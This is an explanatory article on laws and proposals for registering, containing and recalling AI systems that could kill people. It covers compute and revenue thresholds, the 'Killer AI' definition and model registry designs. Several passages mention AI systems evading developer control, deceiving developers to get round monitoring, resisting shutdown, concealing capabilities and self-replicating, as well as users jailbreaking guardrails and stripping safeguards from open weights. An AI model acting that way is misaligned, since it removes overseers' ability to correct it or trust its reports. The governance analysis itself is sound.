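# Registration, containment and recall of AI systems that could kill people

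## What do registration, containment and recall mean?

Registration, containment and recall are duties that governments already place on people who make or hold dangerous things. In the United States, most people who keep certain highly dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections. Carmakers recall vehicles when an accelerator pedal sticks. Since 2023, researchers and then legislators have proposed similar duties for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could cause deaths, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon or enabling a catastrophic cyberattack.

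Registration is a duty to tell an authority that a system exists and to provide specified facts about it. It does not require the authority's approval, unlike a licence, which the authority can refuse or later revoke. Containment means keeping a system inside a secured setting, with limits on who may use it and what it can reach. Recall means withdrawing, disabling or repairing a system that people already use, either because an authority orders it or because a standing legal duty requires it.

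### How a developer makes and releases a model

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained how AI models are trained in his *Written Testimony* to the US Senate in July 2023. A modern AI model is essentially a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer's computers run the model over a vast body of data and repeatedly make small changes to those numbers to improve its output. A language model is trained to predict the next word. The model behind ChatGPT had 175 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on several hundred billion words. In the next phase, the model learns to answer questions from sample conversations produced by paid participants. Thousands of people then rank its answers, which steers it away from bad ones. Russell told the senators that the ranking phase made help with bioweapons less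 frequent but did not eliminate it.

The finished numbers are called the model's weights. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In 2023, a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run once finished, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse a powerful model than to build one, although running the largest models usually requires renting data-centre hardware.

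A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. The developer can then watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch everything off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Outside researchers and small companies gain a good deal from open-weight releases, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall weights after their release. The safeguards are also weaker, because much of what makes a model refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can retrain them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

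A deployer is a business that uses someone else's model in its own product or service. The distinction between developer and deployer matters for recall because a developer who withdraws a model also disables whatever deployers have built on it.

### A fictional model, from training to withdrawal

Suppose that a fictional company, Larkfield, plans a model named Heron, which it intends as a research assistant for biologists.

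Registration could begin before Heron exists. Larkfield would tell an authority who owns the company, that a large training run is about to start, and how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in the run) it will take. Once it had filed this form, Larkfield could start training. If it needed a licence to develop, the paperwork might be identical, but Larkfield would have to wait for the authority's approval. If an inspector found that one stolen password would expose the weights, the authority could refuse the licence until Larkfield had fixed the problem.

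Training can take several months, and developers commonly save working copies of the model along the way. A thief could take one of those copies as easily as the final model, so containment has to start well before the product is ready. Larkfield would keep the weights on guarded servers, limit access to a short list of staff, and cut Heron off from the open internet while testers look for dangerous abilities.

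The tests show that Heron can help to generate new vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict which variants of a pathogen would escape the immunity that vaccines give. Anderljung and colleagues used such an assistant as their example of a model with severe risks but some safe uses. They would let the developer release it with identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and strict monitoring. If Heron could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture on its own, they would have Larkfield keep it off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it. If the law required a licence to deploy, Larkfield would now submit its test results and wait again, roughly as a drug company does.

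Larkfield releases Heron as a hosted model, and a vaccine manufacturer builds it into its laboratory software. Eight months later, a user finds a phrasing that gets past the guardrails. Larkfield can repair Heron by blocking the phrasing while leaving the model running, stop taking new customers, or shut Heron down for everybody, which would also stop the manufacturer's software from working. The European Union's AI Act calls the second of these a withdrawal and the third a recall. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a withdrawal as a measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall as a measure to get back, take out of service or disable a system that deployers already have.

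If Larkfield had instead published Heron's weights on the day of release, it could still delete the download page, but copies on other people's machines would keep running. Containment would no longer be possible, and a recall would work only on copies whose holders chose to comply. The register would still be useful because officials could see who made Heron and what the company reported about it. A licensing requirement would have helped only if the authority had refused the licence before the weights were published.

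Careful developers can end up in the same position by accident. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the files on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

### The proposals of 2023

Three early proposals, all made within about three months in 2023, differed considerably in how they reached the idea that an unsafe model should be taken off the market.

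When technologists called for a six-month pause in AI research, Hilary Sutcliffe, an adviser to the AI & Equality Initiative at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, replied that the pause had the wrong target. Her essay of April 26, *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (Sutcliffe, 2023), called for three companies to take down their language models immediately, naming ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples. The products could return only after a broad coalition of citizens, academics, politicians, regulators and businesses had agreed on what was acceptable and how to achieve it technically and legally.

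She chose the word recall deliberately because she saw a language model as a faulty product that should never have gone on sale. She thought it should be removed, whatever researchers went on doing. She also thought a recall would be cheap. Toyota's recall of 8.1 million cars over sticking pedals cost $3.2 billion, whereas the AI companies would only have to take down software that, she wrote, was earning them nothing.

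The comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts only the maker's costs, and withdrawing a model can also disrupt the people who depend on it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised against uses of a model in which its sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous, unless robust precautions were in place. Sutcliffe's case for the danger rested on a presentation by two technology critics, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. She did not say which authority could order the recall or what test a returning product would have to pass.

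*Frontier AI Regulation*, which appeared in July, is in large part an attempt to design that missing machinery. Its many contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The word "could" matters because they wanted some duties to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They left out narrow tools, such as a model that searches for toxic compounds, for which they preferred more targeted rules.

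The argument for special treatment was that an authority that inspects only the finished product in a particular use, such as a medical device, may act too late. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, when users find new ways of prompting a model or connect it to new tools. People who try to defeat a released model's safeguards can succeed. Models also spread through publication, theft or imitation by competitors.

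From this Anderljung and colleagues derived three "building blocks":

- processes for setting safety standards, with experts and civil society taking part;
- registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are building;
- mechanisms to make developers comply with the standards.

They described several ways to secure compliance. The mildest was voluntary certification, which they expected to fall short. An authority could also have the power to fine offenders or bar them from the market. A stronger option was licensing, which they considered justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 might place a burden on developers far out of proportion to the risk.

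Where a licence was warranted, they saw reasons to require one for development as well as for release. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies often use a model internally, or test it on small groups, long before the public sees it. Their closest precedent was the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins. It combines registration with handling rules, inspections and security checks on people, so it is both a register and a containment regime.

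They asked for comparatively little on recall. They said developers should repeat a light risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and should keep the legal and technical ability to "roll back" a released model at short notice. They suggested that developers could keep that ability by not publishing the weights until doing so looked sufficiently safe. Under this proposal the developer decides when to roll a model back, whereas Sutcliffe demanded that the products be removed immediately.

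Stuart Russell took a stricter position when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on July 25, 2023 (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He said that effective regulation would first require licensing providers and registering hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. He argued that neither need be onerous, since about 50,000 new restaurants open in the US every year even though each needs about ten permits. He also asked for a new federal agency with the power to make rules, because Congress could not legislate fast enough to keep up with the field.

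Russell's main demand was that a system that exhibited unacceptable behaviour "should be withdrawn from the market immediately", possibly with a fine for the provider. The unacceptable behaviours he listed included copying itself, breaking into other computers and defaming real people. Elsewhere in the testimony he said the same of systems that give guidance on biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted every AI system to meet basic safety requirements, with the provider responsible for showing that it did. He added a termination obligation, under which providers would have to build in a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system and all its copies, and to use it when they detected, for example, self-replication.

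Applied literally, these rules would have removed all the systems on the market in 2023. Russell described how ChatGPT had produced false reports of a sexual harassment case against a law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor, and he held that systems that defame real people could not stay on sale. His proposal was therefore close to Sutcliffe's recall in practice, but it included a general rule and an agency to apply it.

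He acknowledged that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would identify exactly the systems that threaten human survival, and that a system could meet all the basic requirements and still do harm. He also thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, so it is unclear how a provider could terminate copies held by others.

### What is law in December 2026

Some registration is already compulsory. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once its general-purpose model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or once it becomes known that the model will. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. *Article 49* sets a wider duty to enter "high-risk" systems in an EU database, which concerns particular uses such as law enforcement and border control. Orrick's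 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for these systems have been postponed to December 2, 2027.

New York has enacted a registration duty that starts on January 1, 2027. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, in Public.Law's edition, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The section contains no safety test for the developer to pass, so the duty is registration rather than licensing.

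Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. This power has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's notice *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The law requires containment only in part. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that from January, large developers in New York must publish safety frameworks that cover the security of their weights. The state does not require them to confine a dangerous model to a laboratory, and neither its statute nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models require a developer to get a licence before training or release. A compulsory shutdown mechanism of the sort Russell wanted is also still a proposal in New York. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported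 in September that Governor Kathy Hochul's administration was considering whether to add "kill switches" to the law.

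## When does an AI system count as capable of lethal harm?

A law that makes companies register, contain or recall lethal AI systems has to distinguish those systems from all others. In July 2023 Nathan Summers and Sergio Coronado, of a Luxembourg non-profit that teaches technology to school students, published what they believed was the first attempt to define them. Legislators have since used computing power and revenue, rather than such a definition, to decide which models and companies to cover, though they also specify how many deaths would make a catastrophe.

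### Counting the steps between output and harm

*On Defining “Killer AI”* (Summers and Coronado, 2023), a Mercatus Center policy brief, defines a Killer AI as a system using AI techniques that "either by design or by circumstance, directly lead to physical harm or death".

The words "by circumstance" cover systems that nobody built to hurt people. Self-driving cars, for example, are meant to carry passengers, but they have killed passengers and pedestrians, and someone could use one to deliver a bomb.

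"Directly" is harder to define. Cars and armed drones, which the brief calls physical systems, act on the world through their own hardware, so the link between the system and a death is clear. A virtual system, such as a chatbot, a hiring algorithm or the software that picks posts for a social media feed, only produces output, and something else has to happen before anybody gets hurt.

For virtual systems, the proposed test is based on liability law, where a claimant must show that an injury would not have happened but for the defendant's act. Almost any death has many causes that meet this condition, so the test also limits the number of human actions, called reactions, that must follow the system's output before harm occurs. The system is directly responsible if *n* < *T*(*s*), where *n* is the number of reactions needed and *T* is a threshold that rises with the severity *s* of the possible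 harm. A system whose output needs only one reaction always counts, so *T* is at least two even for the mildest harm.

The count would mean little without a rule for what makes one reaction, because anyone can split an action into smaller ones indefinitely. To make a chemical weapon, a person has to buy ingredients, find a laboratory and perhaps hire chemists. These steps can happen in any order, so the brief treats them as one reaction. A new reaction begins only when a step depends on the completion of the previous one and someone makes a new decision.

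Severity has four grades, from least to most serious:

1. harm to one person or a few;
2. harm to many;
3. death of one person or a few;
4. death of many.

A single death therefore ranks above any number of injuries. The paper justifies this on the grounds that people can recover from injuries, but acknowledges that others might swap the two middle grades.

A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a Killer AI, however careful its makers were. The software's decision goes straight to the steering and brakes, so the number of human actions between the decision and the collision is zero, which is below any threshold.

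The brief's example of a single reaction is the death of Molly Russell, a British girl who took her own life in 2017. According to Summers and Coronado, the coroner's inquest found that the algorithms of Instagram and Pinterest had flooded her feeds with material that romanticised self-harm and suicide. They count her act as the one reaction, but not her distress, because she did not choose it. One reaction is always below the threshold, so the recommendation software qualifies.

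This is the most disputable of the paper's cases. The paper is more cautious about a troubled person who reads propaganda in a feed, becomes radicalised and commits an act of terror. It says that responsibility then depends on how much human agency went into the attack, and that a potential terrorist's earlier state of mind is probably more complex. That may well be right, but the difference between the cases then rests on a judgement about causes, which counting steps was supposed to replace.

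Researchers once turned a drug-discovery algorithm towards toxic compounds, and in six hours it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Two reactions would have to follow before any of them could kill, because someone would have to synthesise the compound and then release it. For the algorithm to count as a Killer AI, the threshold for the death of many people would have to be three or more reactions. The brief does not give a number. Summers and Coronado write only that the threshold would be significantly higher in such cases, and that the system would be responsible unless the user had taken enough further steps.

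They would have a group of developers, academics and "sufficiently educated legislators" judge the severity of each system case by case. They also do not define the boundary between "few" and "many". They think this ambiguity could help because it lets the group approach a case from conflicting viewpoints, but it would also make it harder for a company to know in advance whether it had to register a product.

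The number of human decisions also changes when people connect a model to new tools. The brief mentions Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that set its own objectives and carried them out, as an early sign that humans might no longer be part of the chain. If an AI agent ordered the ingredients and ran an automated laboratory, the same weapon design might need one human decision or none. The model would then be closer to meeting the definition, even though the model itself had not changed.

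Summers and Coronado define a class of systems but do not propose a registry or a recall. In an opinion piece for Fox News, Summers described the framework as a possible foundation for legislation. A registry based on their definition would be enormous, since it would cover cars, social media feeds and any chatbot whose advice could lead a user to a fatal act.

### The death and damage figures in laws and bills

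Legislators have defined the category far more narrowly. California enacted its law on frontier models in September 2025, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). Two later laws adopted its definition almost word for word, with the same figures: the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois law kept the figures.

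The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses lower figures and would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

| Law or bill | People | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress) | 10 or more deaths | $100 million or more in economic damage | Bill dated July 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | In force since January 2026 |
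| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, leaving out any fall in share values | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | In force from January 1, 2027 |

In each case, meeting either figure is enough. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* summarizes the Californian test as more than 50 deaths, but serious injuries count equally, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would also meet the test.

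The figure of fifty people is not a technical boundary. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives the figure as 100. A previous California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, referred to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

The state laws also limit how the harm comes about. It must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

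- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The test is whether the developer's work on the model, or the use of it, would "materially contribute" to the deaths, however many steps come in between. A model that gave expert help with a nerve agent to a terrorist could therefore qualify even though the terrorist still had to make and release the agent. The laws exclude information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

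All three of Summers and Coronado's cases fall outside these statutes, which apply only to foundation models. Developers train these models on broad data and design them for general output, and people can adapt them to many tasks. Software that drives a car or ranks posts does not normally fit that description, and one death would be too few anyway. The drug-discovery algorithm is a more awkward omission, because a chemical weapon is the kind of harm the legislators had in mind, but the algorithm is a narrow tool and so is not covered. Anderljung and colleagues also left out narrow tools, but they wanted targeted rules for them, which the state laws do not include.

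### Deaths that have happened and deaths that someone could foresee

The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths refers to deaths that have already occurred. It is part of the bill's definition of a "covered incident", which would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to act. The state laws apply their threshold of fifty people to possible events. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of such an event, and they require large developers to assess that risk, publish how they manage it and summarise the results when they release a model.

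Only a forward-looking approach can prevent the first disaster, but it requires a forecast, and the statutes do not specify how likely an event must be before the risk is material. Suppose that one model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another carries a 50% chance of an accident that kills 40. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first model and 20 for the second. Yet only the first model's risk could count as catastrophic, because 40 deaths are too few. The developer would first have to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance is "material".

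The state laws set a much lower threshold for events that have already happened. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which under California's SB 53 include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and any unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. One injured person is therefore enough to require a report, whereas the threshold for planning is in effect 51 victims. Developers may also have to report a model that has harmed nobody if it deceives them to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

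Lieu's bill has a similar mixture. Only one of its four kinds of incident involves deaths or damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of a capability or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. All of them must occur outside structured testing. A government that acted on the other three kinds could step in before anybody died. If it waited until an engineered virus had killed ten people, switching off the model would probably be too late to stop the outbreak.

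The deaths must also result from conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". That wording suits an AI agent that goes wrong better than it suits deliberate misuse. If a terrorist persuades a hosted model to help with a weapon, the developer did not intend the help, and the word "or" suggests that the developer's lack of intent is enough. But a company could argue that the conduct was intended, because the system did what the person operating it asked.

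### Compute, cost and company size as stand-ins

Legislators usually use training compute, rather than any of the death figures, to decide which models a law covers. They can measure compute, but nobody can count the future victims of a model that does not exist yet. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26, ten times as many. Providers can contest the EU's presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, whereas the states' threshold is fixed.

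Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before a training run begins, and an inspector could in principle check it against hardware records. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider how early a developer could know it was covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It would be hard to find another measure that does as well on all three criteria.

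Lieu's bill sets its threshold in dollars instead, covering systems whose developers used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US market prices for cloud computing. Earlier versions of New York's law also had a $100 million compute-cost test, which the legislature later replaced, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

To compare the cost test with the others, one has to assume a price and a speed. Suppose that renting one AI chip costs $2 an hour and that the chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages at 40% of its peak rate:

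- $100 million ÷ $2 per chip-hour = 50 million chip-hours
- 50 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.8×10^11 chip-seconds
- 1.8×10^11 chip-seconds × 4×10^14 operations per second ≈ 7×10^25 operations

On these assumptions, the federal threshold would fall between the European and state thresholds, and a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million. But at a price of $1 an hour, $100 million would buy about 1.4×10^26 operations, and the federal bill would cover fewer models than the state laws.

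A cost test therefore loosens as computing gets cheaper. That keeps it near the frontier and spares small companies, but a model that could help to build a weapon is no safer when an equivalent one can be built for $60 million. A fixed number of operations has the opposite fault, since it covers more and more ordinary models over time. The bill deals with this by having officials update its definitions every year.

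Company size is the other common filter. The heavier duties in the state laws apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under California's law. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses $500 million, but counts only revenue from the covered technology. A conglomerate that earned billions from advertising and little from its model would meet the state revenue threshold but not the federal one. Neither threshold measures danger, and a start-up with a billion dollars from investors and few customers could train an equally capable model and stay below both.

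Testing a model's capabilities would measure the danger more directly, for example by checking whether the model can guide a novice through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. The state laws require large developers to define capability thresholds in their published safety frameworks, but each company sets its own. Two developers could therefore test equally capable models and reach different conclusions about whether they could kill people.

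Good tests are also becoming harder to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities it tracks are getting harder to measure as they improve. Those abilities concern AI research, not weapons, but a regulator who relied on a fixed set of tests could face the same problem.

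### Strong models below the compute line

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that weaken the case for a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report on the statement, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

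The state laws would still apply to Anthropic as a company if even one of its models had passed the threshold, but most of their duties concern particular frontier models. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents that involve one. For other foundation models, SB 53 only encourages incident reports. If a Claude model trained with 5×10^25 operations got out of control and injured someone, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to tell the state. The EU's presumption would cover the same model, but the $100 million test in Lieu's bill would not, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour.

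Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many of these models again. It would also cover weaker models from other developers, and the threshold would have to be lowered again as training methods improved.

Kaplan's statement was a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture the effect of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

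Figures that IT之家 reports for three OpenAI models show the size of that omission. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity calls loss a better measure than compute alone, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz adds that loss scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into units, which makes it hard to compare companies.

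Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including capability benchmarks after full training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and independent auditors working inside the companies. These would track general ability and loss of control much better than a count of operations, but would still reveal little about a moderately able model with unusual knowledge of viruses.

### Regulating companies instead of models

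A year and a half earlier, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had drawn a more radical conclusion in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that the law should apply to large developers, whatever the properties of their individual models.

Part of their case is that training compute was already a poor guide to ability. When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, supporters of the 10^26 threshold meant it to catch the generation after GPT-4, which they expected to be bigger. OpenAI instead released o1, which improved by reasoning at length before it answered, and the much smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this kind also get better when they have more time to think, so their ability depends partly on compute used long after training. A company can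 also run dozens of small models together as one system, which might be as dangerous as a single large model even if none of them reaches the threshold.

They also doubt that anyone can define training compute well enough for a statute. Developers now train models partly on text that other models have generated, and it is unclear whether the computing behind that text counts. Runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and some experimental training adds nothing useful, so a statute would also have to specify whether to count that computing. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its computing might count as training. The state laws settle part of this by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but they do not mention generated data or failed runs. States could give different answers, and a company near the threshold would have good reason to choose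 whichever counting method suited it best.

They do not favor a trigger based on dangerous abilities either. Experts disagree about which abilities matter and how to detect them, and such abilities may emerge in the middle of training, when they are hardest to assess. The trigger would also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation, and the public depends heavily on these companies for what it knows about their models.

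Finally, many risks aren't tied to a particular model. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's own procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, and American regulators supervise the whole institution. Drug regulators can approve products individually because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

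Their sample trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another amount, or count only spending on compute. The authors expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology and to be easier for non-specialists to follow. Companies could report at regular intervals on everything they were training or running, so they would no longer have to argue over whether an altered model was a new one.

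Kaplan's figures strengthen this argument considerably. A company that spends billions on research would be covered whether its latest model took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train.

The obvious way to cheat is to split the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would stand out. That seems a fair answer. They are less sure about dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier. They accept that their approach might not be enough if many such models could help people make biological weapons, and admit that they have no very good answer to that problem. They write that strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

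This weakness is serious for systems that could kill, because a small laboratory could spend a few million dollars on a model that designs pathogens and never come near a $1 billion threshold. The trigger works well for deciding who must register and open their security to inspection, but less well for recalls. A recall order has to name the system to withdraw, and an official cannot tell from a company's size which of its twenty models is dangerous. A statute could use spending to decide which companies to supervise and evidence about each system to decide what to confine or switch off. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for this, since they accept that rules for companies may include requirements about particular models.

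### Systems that are meant to kill

Summers and Coronado consider autonomous weapons the clearest kind of Killer AI because they can cause death with no human reaction in between. The laws on frontier models mostly do not cover these weapons.

The California, New York and Illinois statutes exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in an attack that killed 60 enemy soldiers, the developer would not have to treat those deaths as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion is narrower than a military exemption, because the developer keeps its duties for every other use of the model and the wording does not mention foreign armed forces. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if a model escapes its operators' control during a lawful mission and kills the wrong people. Many weapons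 would be outside the statutes anyway, because software that only steers a drone or recognises a tank is not a foundation model.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no exemption for the military, but it would count deaths caused by a weapon as an incident only if they followed from unintended conduct. A system that killed ten civilians by mistake could qualify if it met the cost test and came from a company with enough revenue from the technology. Any duties would fall on the armed forces' suppliers, because the armed forces themselves do not sell AI services. When officials update the definitions, they would have to consider the need to cover organisations whose work could advance AI for national security, including chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities.

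The EU takes the simplest position by excluding, in Article 2 of its AI Act, systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*).

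## What would a registry record, and who could see it?

A model registry is a government database where developers list their AI systems and provide facts about each system and about themselves. Officials can use it to find out which systems exist and whom to call in an emergency. A legislature can also make it unlawful to sell or use an unlisted system.

Governments already keep registries of companies and many products. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of company registration, which requires a company to name somebody who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so that anyone it injures can take it to court. The EU makes suppliers register chemicals they produce or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's register of products that contain nuclear material records their design, their safety and the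 limits on who may hold them.

### Registration as an off switch

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who later co-wrote that paper, thinks a ban on trade in unregistered models could work as an off switch. She argued this in a late 2023 talk, *Building an Off Switch for AI*, soon after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove the company's chief executive. The columnist Ezra Klein had concluded from the episode that there was no off switch, because a cautious board could not hold out against billions of dollars.

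Hadfield's answer also starts with how frontier models are funded. Private companies build them with money from investors, who expect to sell the results throughout the economy. The law already controls who may take part in the economy, so a government could shut unregistered models out of the market. Demand for them would then fall, and investors would have less reason to fund more.

Hadfield sketched the scheme four days after signing the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development, and proposed it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. A country would set up a registration office and make it illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model or its services. The ban on giving models away would cover open-weight releases. The ban on buying matters more, because it would give every business customer a reason to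 check that a model is registered. Banks already have to verify their clients, and employers have to check that new staff may legally work. Their compliance departments do this, and the government doesn't pay for it. Hadfield expects this approach to be more reliable than a rule that depends on a few inspectors.

The office could stop legitimate sales of a model by refusing to register it, or by cancelling its registration after somebody found a vulnerability. The developer could still run the model on its own servers, and copies of published weights would keep working. Because the pressure acts mainly on investors, it would probably do more to slow the next model than to halt a dangerous one quickly. It would have little effect on a laboratory funded by the government, and Hadfield limits her argument to private developers. She expects cheating and black markets, but argues that prosecutors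 need a crime to charge people with, which they didn't have in 2023.

I find the grounds for cancellation a harder problem than the black markets.

If the law requires developers only to disclose facts, a company complies by reporting them truthfully, however alarming they are. The office could cancel the entry of a developer that lied or withheld facts. To cancel one because the model was dangerous, it would need a safety standard, which would make the registry a licensing system. When an audience member asked about the difference, Hadfield agreed that registration would evolve into licensing as governments added required tests. Her first version would require only confidential disclosure, since nobody yet knew which other requirements to set. Under it, the office could not shut down a developer that honestly disclosed a dangerous model.

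### What a developer would have to enter

McKernon and colleagues worked the idea up into a detailed design. A developer would have to enter:

- its legal name, address and emergency contact details;
- the model's name, what it does, and whether it is on the market or has been recalled;
- whether users can get the weights, the code or the training data;
- the number of parameters and the training compute, each to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%;
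- the kinds of training data, chosen from a list that includes genetic data and the toxicity of chemicals;
- the general architecture, in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones but not to copy it;
- the total computing capacity behind the model, and the name of any cloud provider;
- the security measures that protect the weights, code and data;
- the results of any evaluations the developer has run;
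- how it monitors the model after release, and what would trigger a response.

For systems that could kill, some of these entries are much more useful than others. Training data and release plans would help an official spot a danger in time to act, while the number of parameters would not. For example, an official who saw that a developer had trained a model on genetic data and planned to publish the weights would have good reason to call the developer before the release, because nobody could cut off access afterwards.

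A model would have to be registered if it passed any of several thresholds for compute, training data or size. For models that specialise in biology, chemical weapons, nuclear technology or cyberattacks, the suggested compute threshold is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. This lower threshold would cover some of the specialised tools that the state laws leave out, though a small drug-discovery algorithm could still fall below it.

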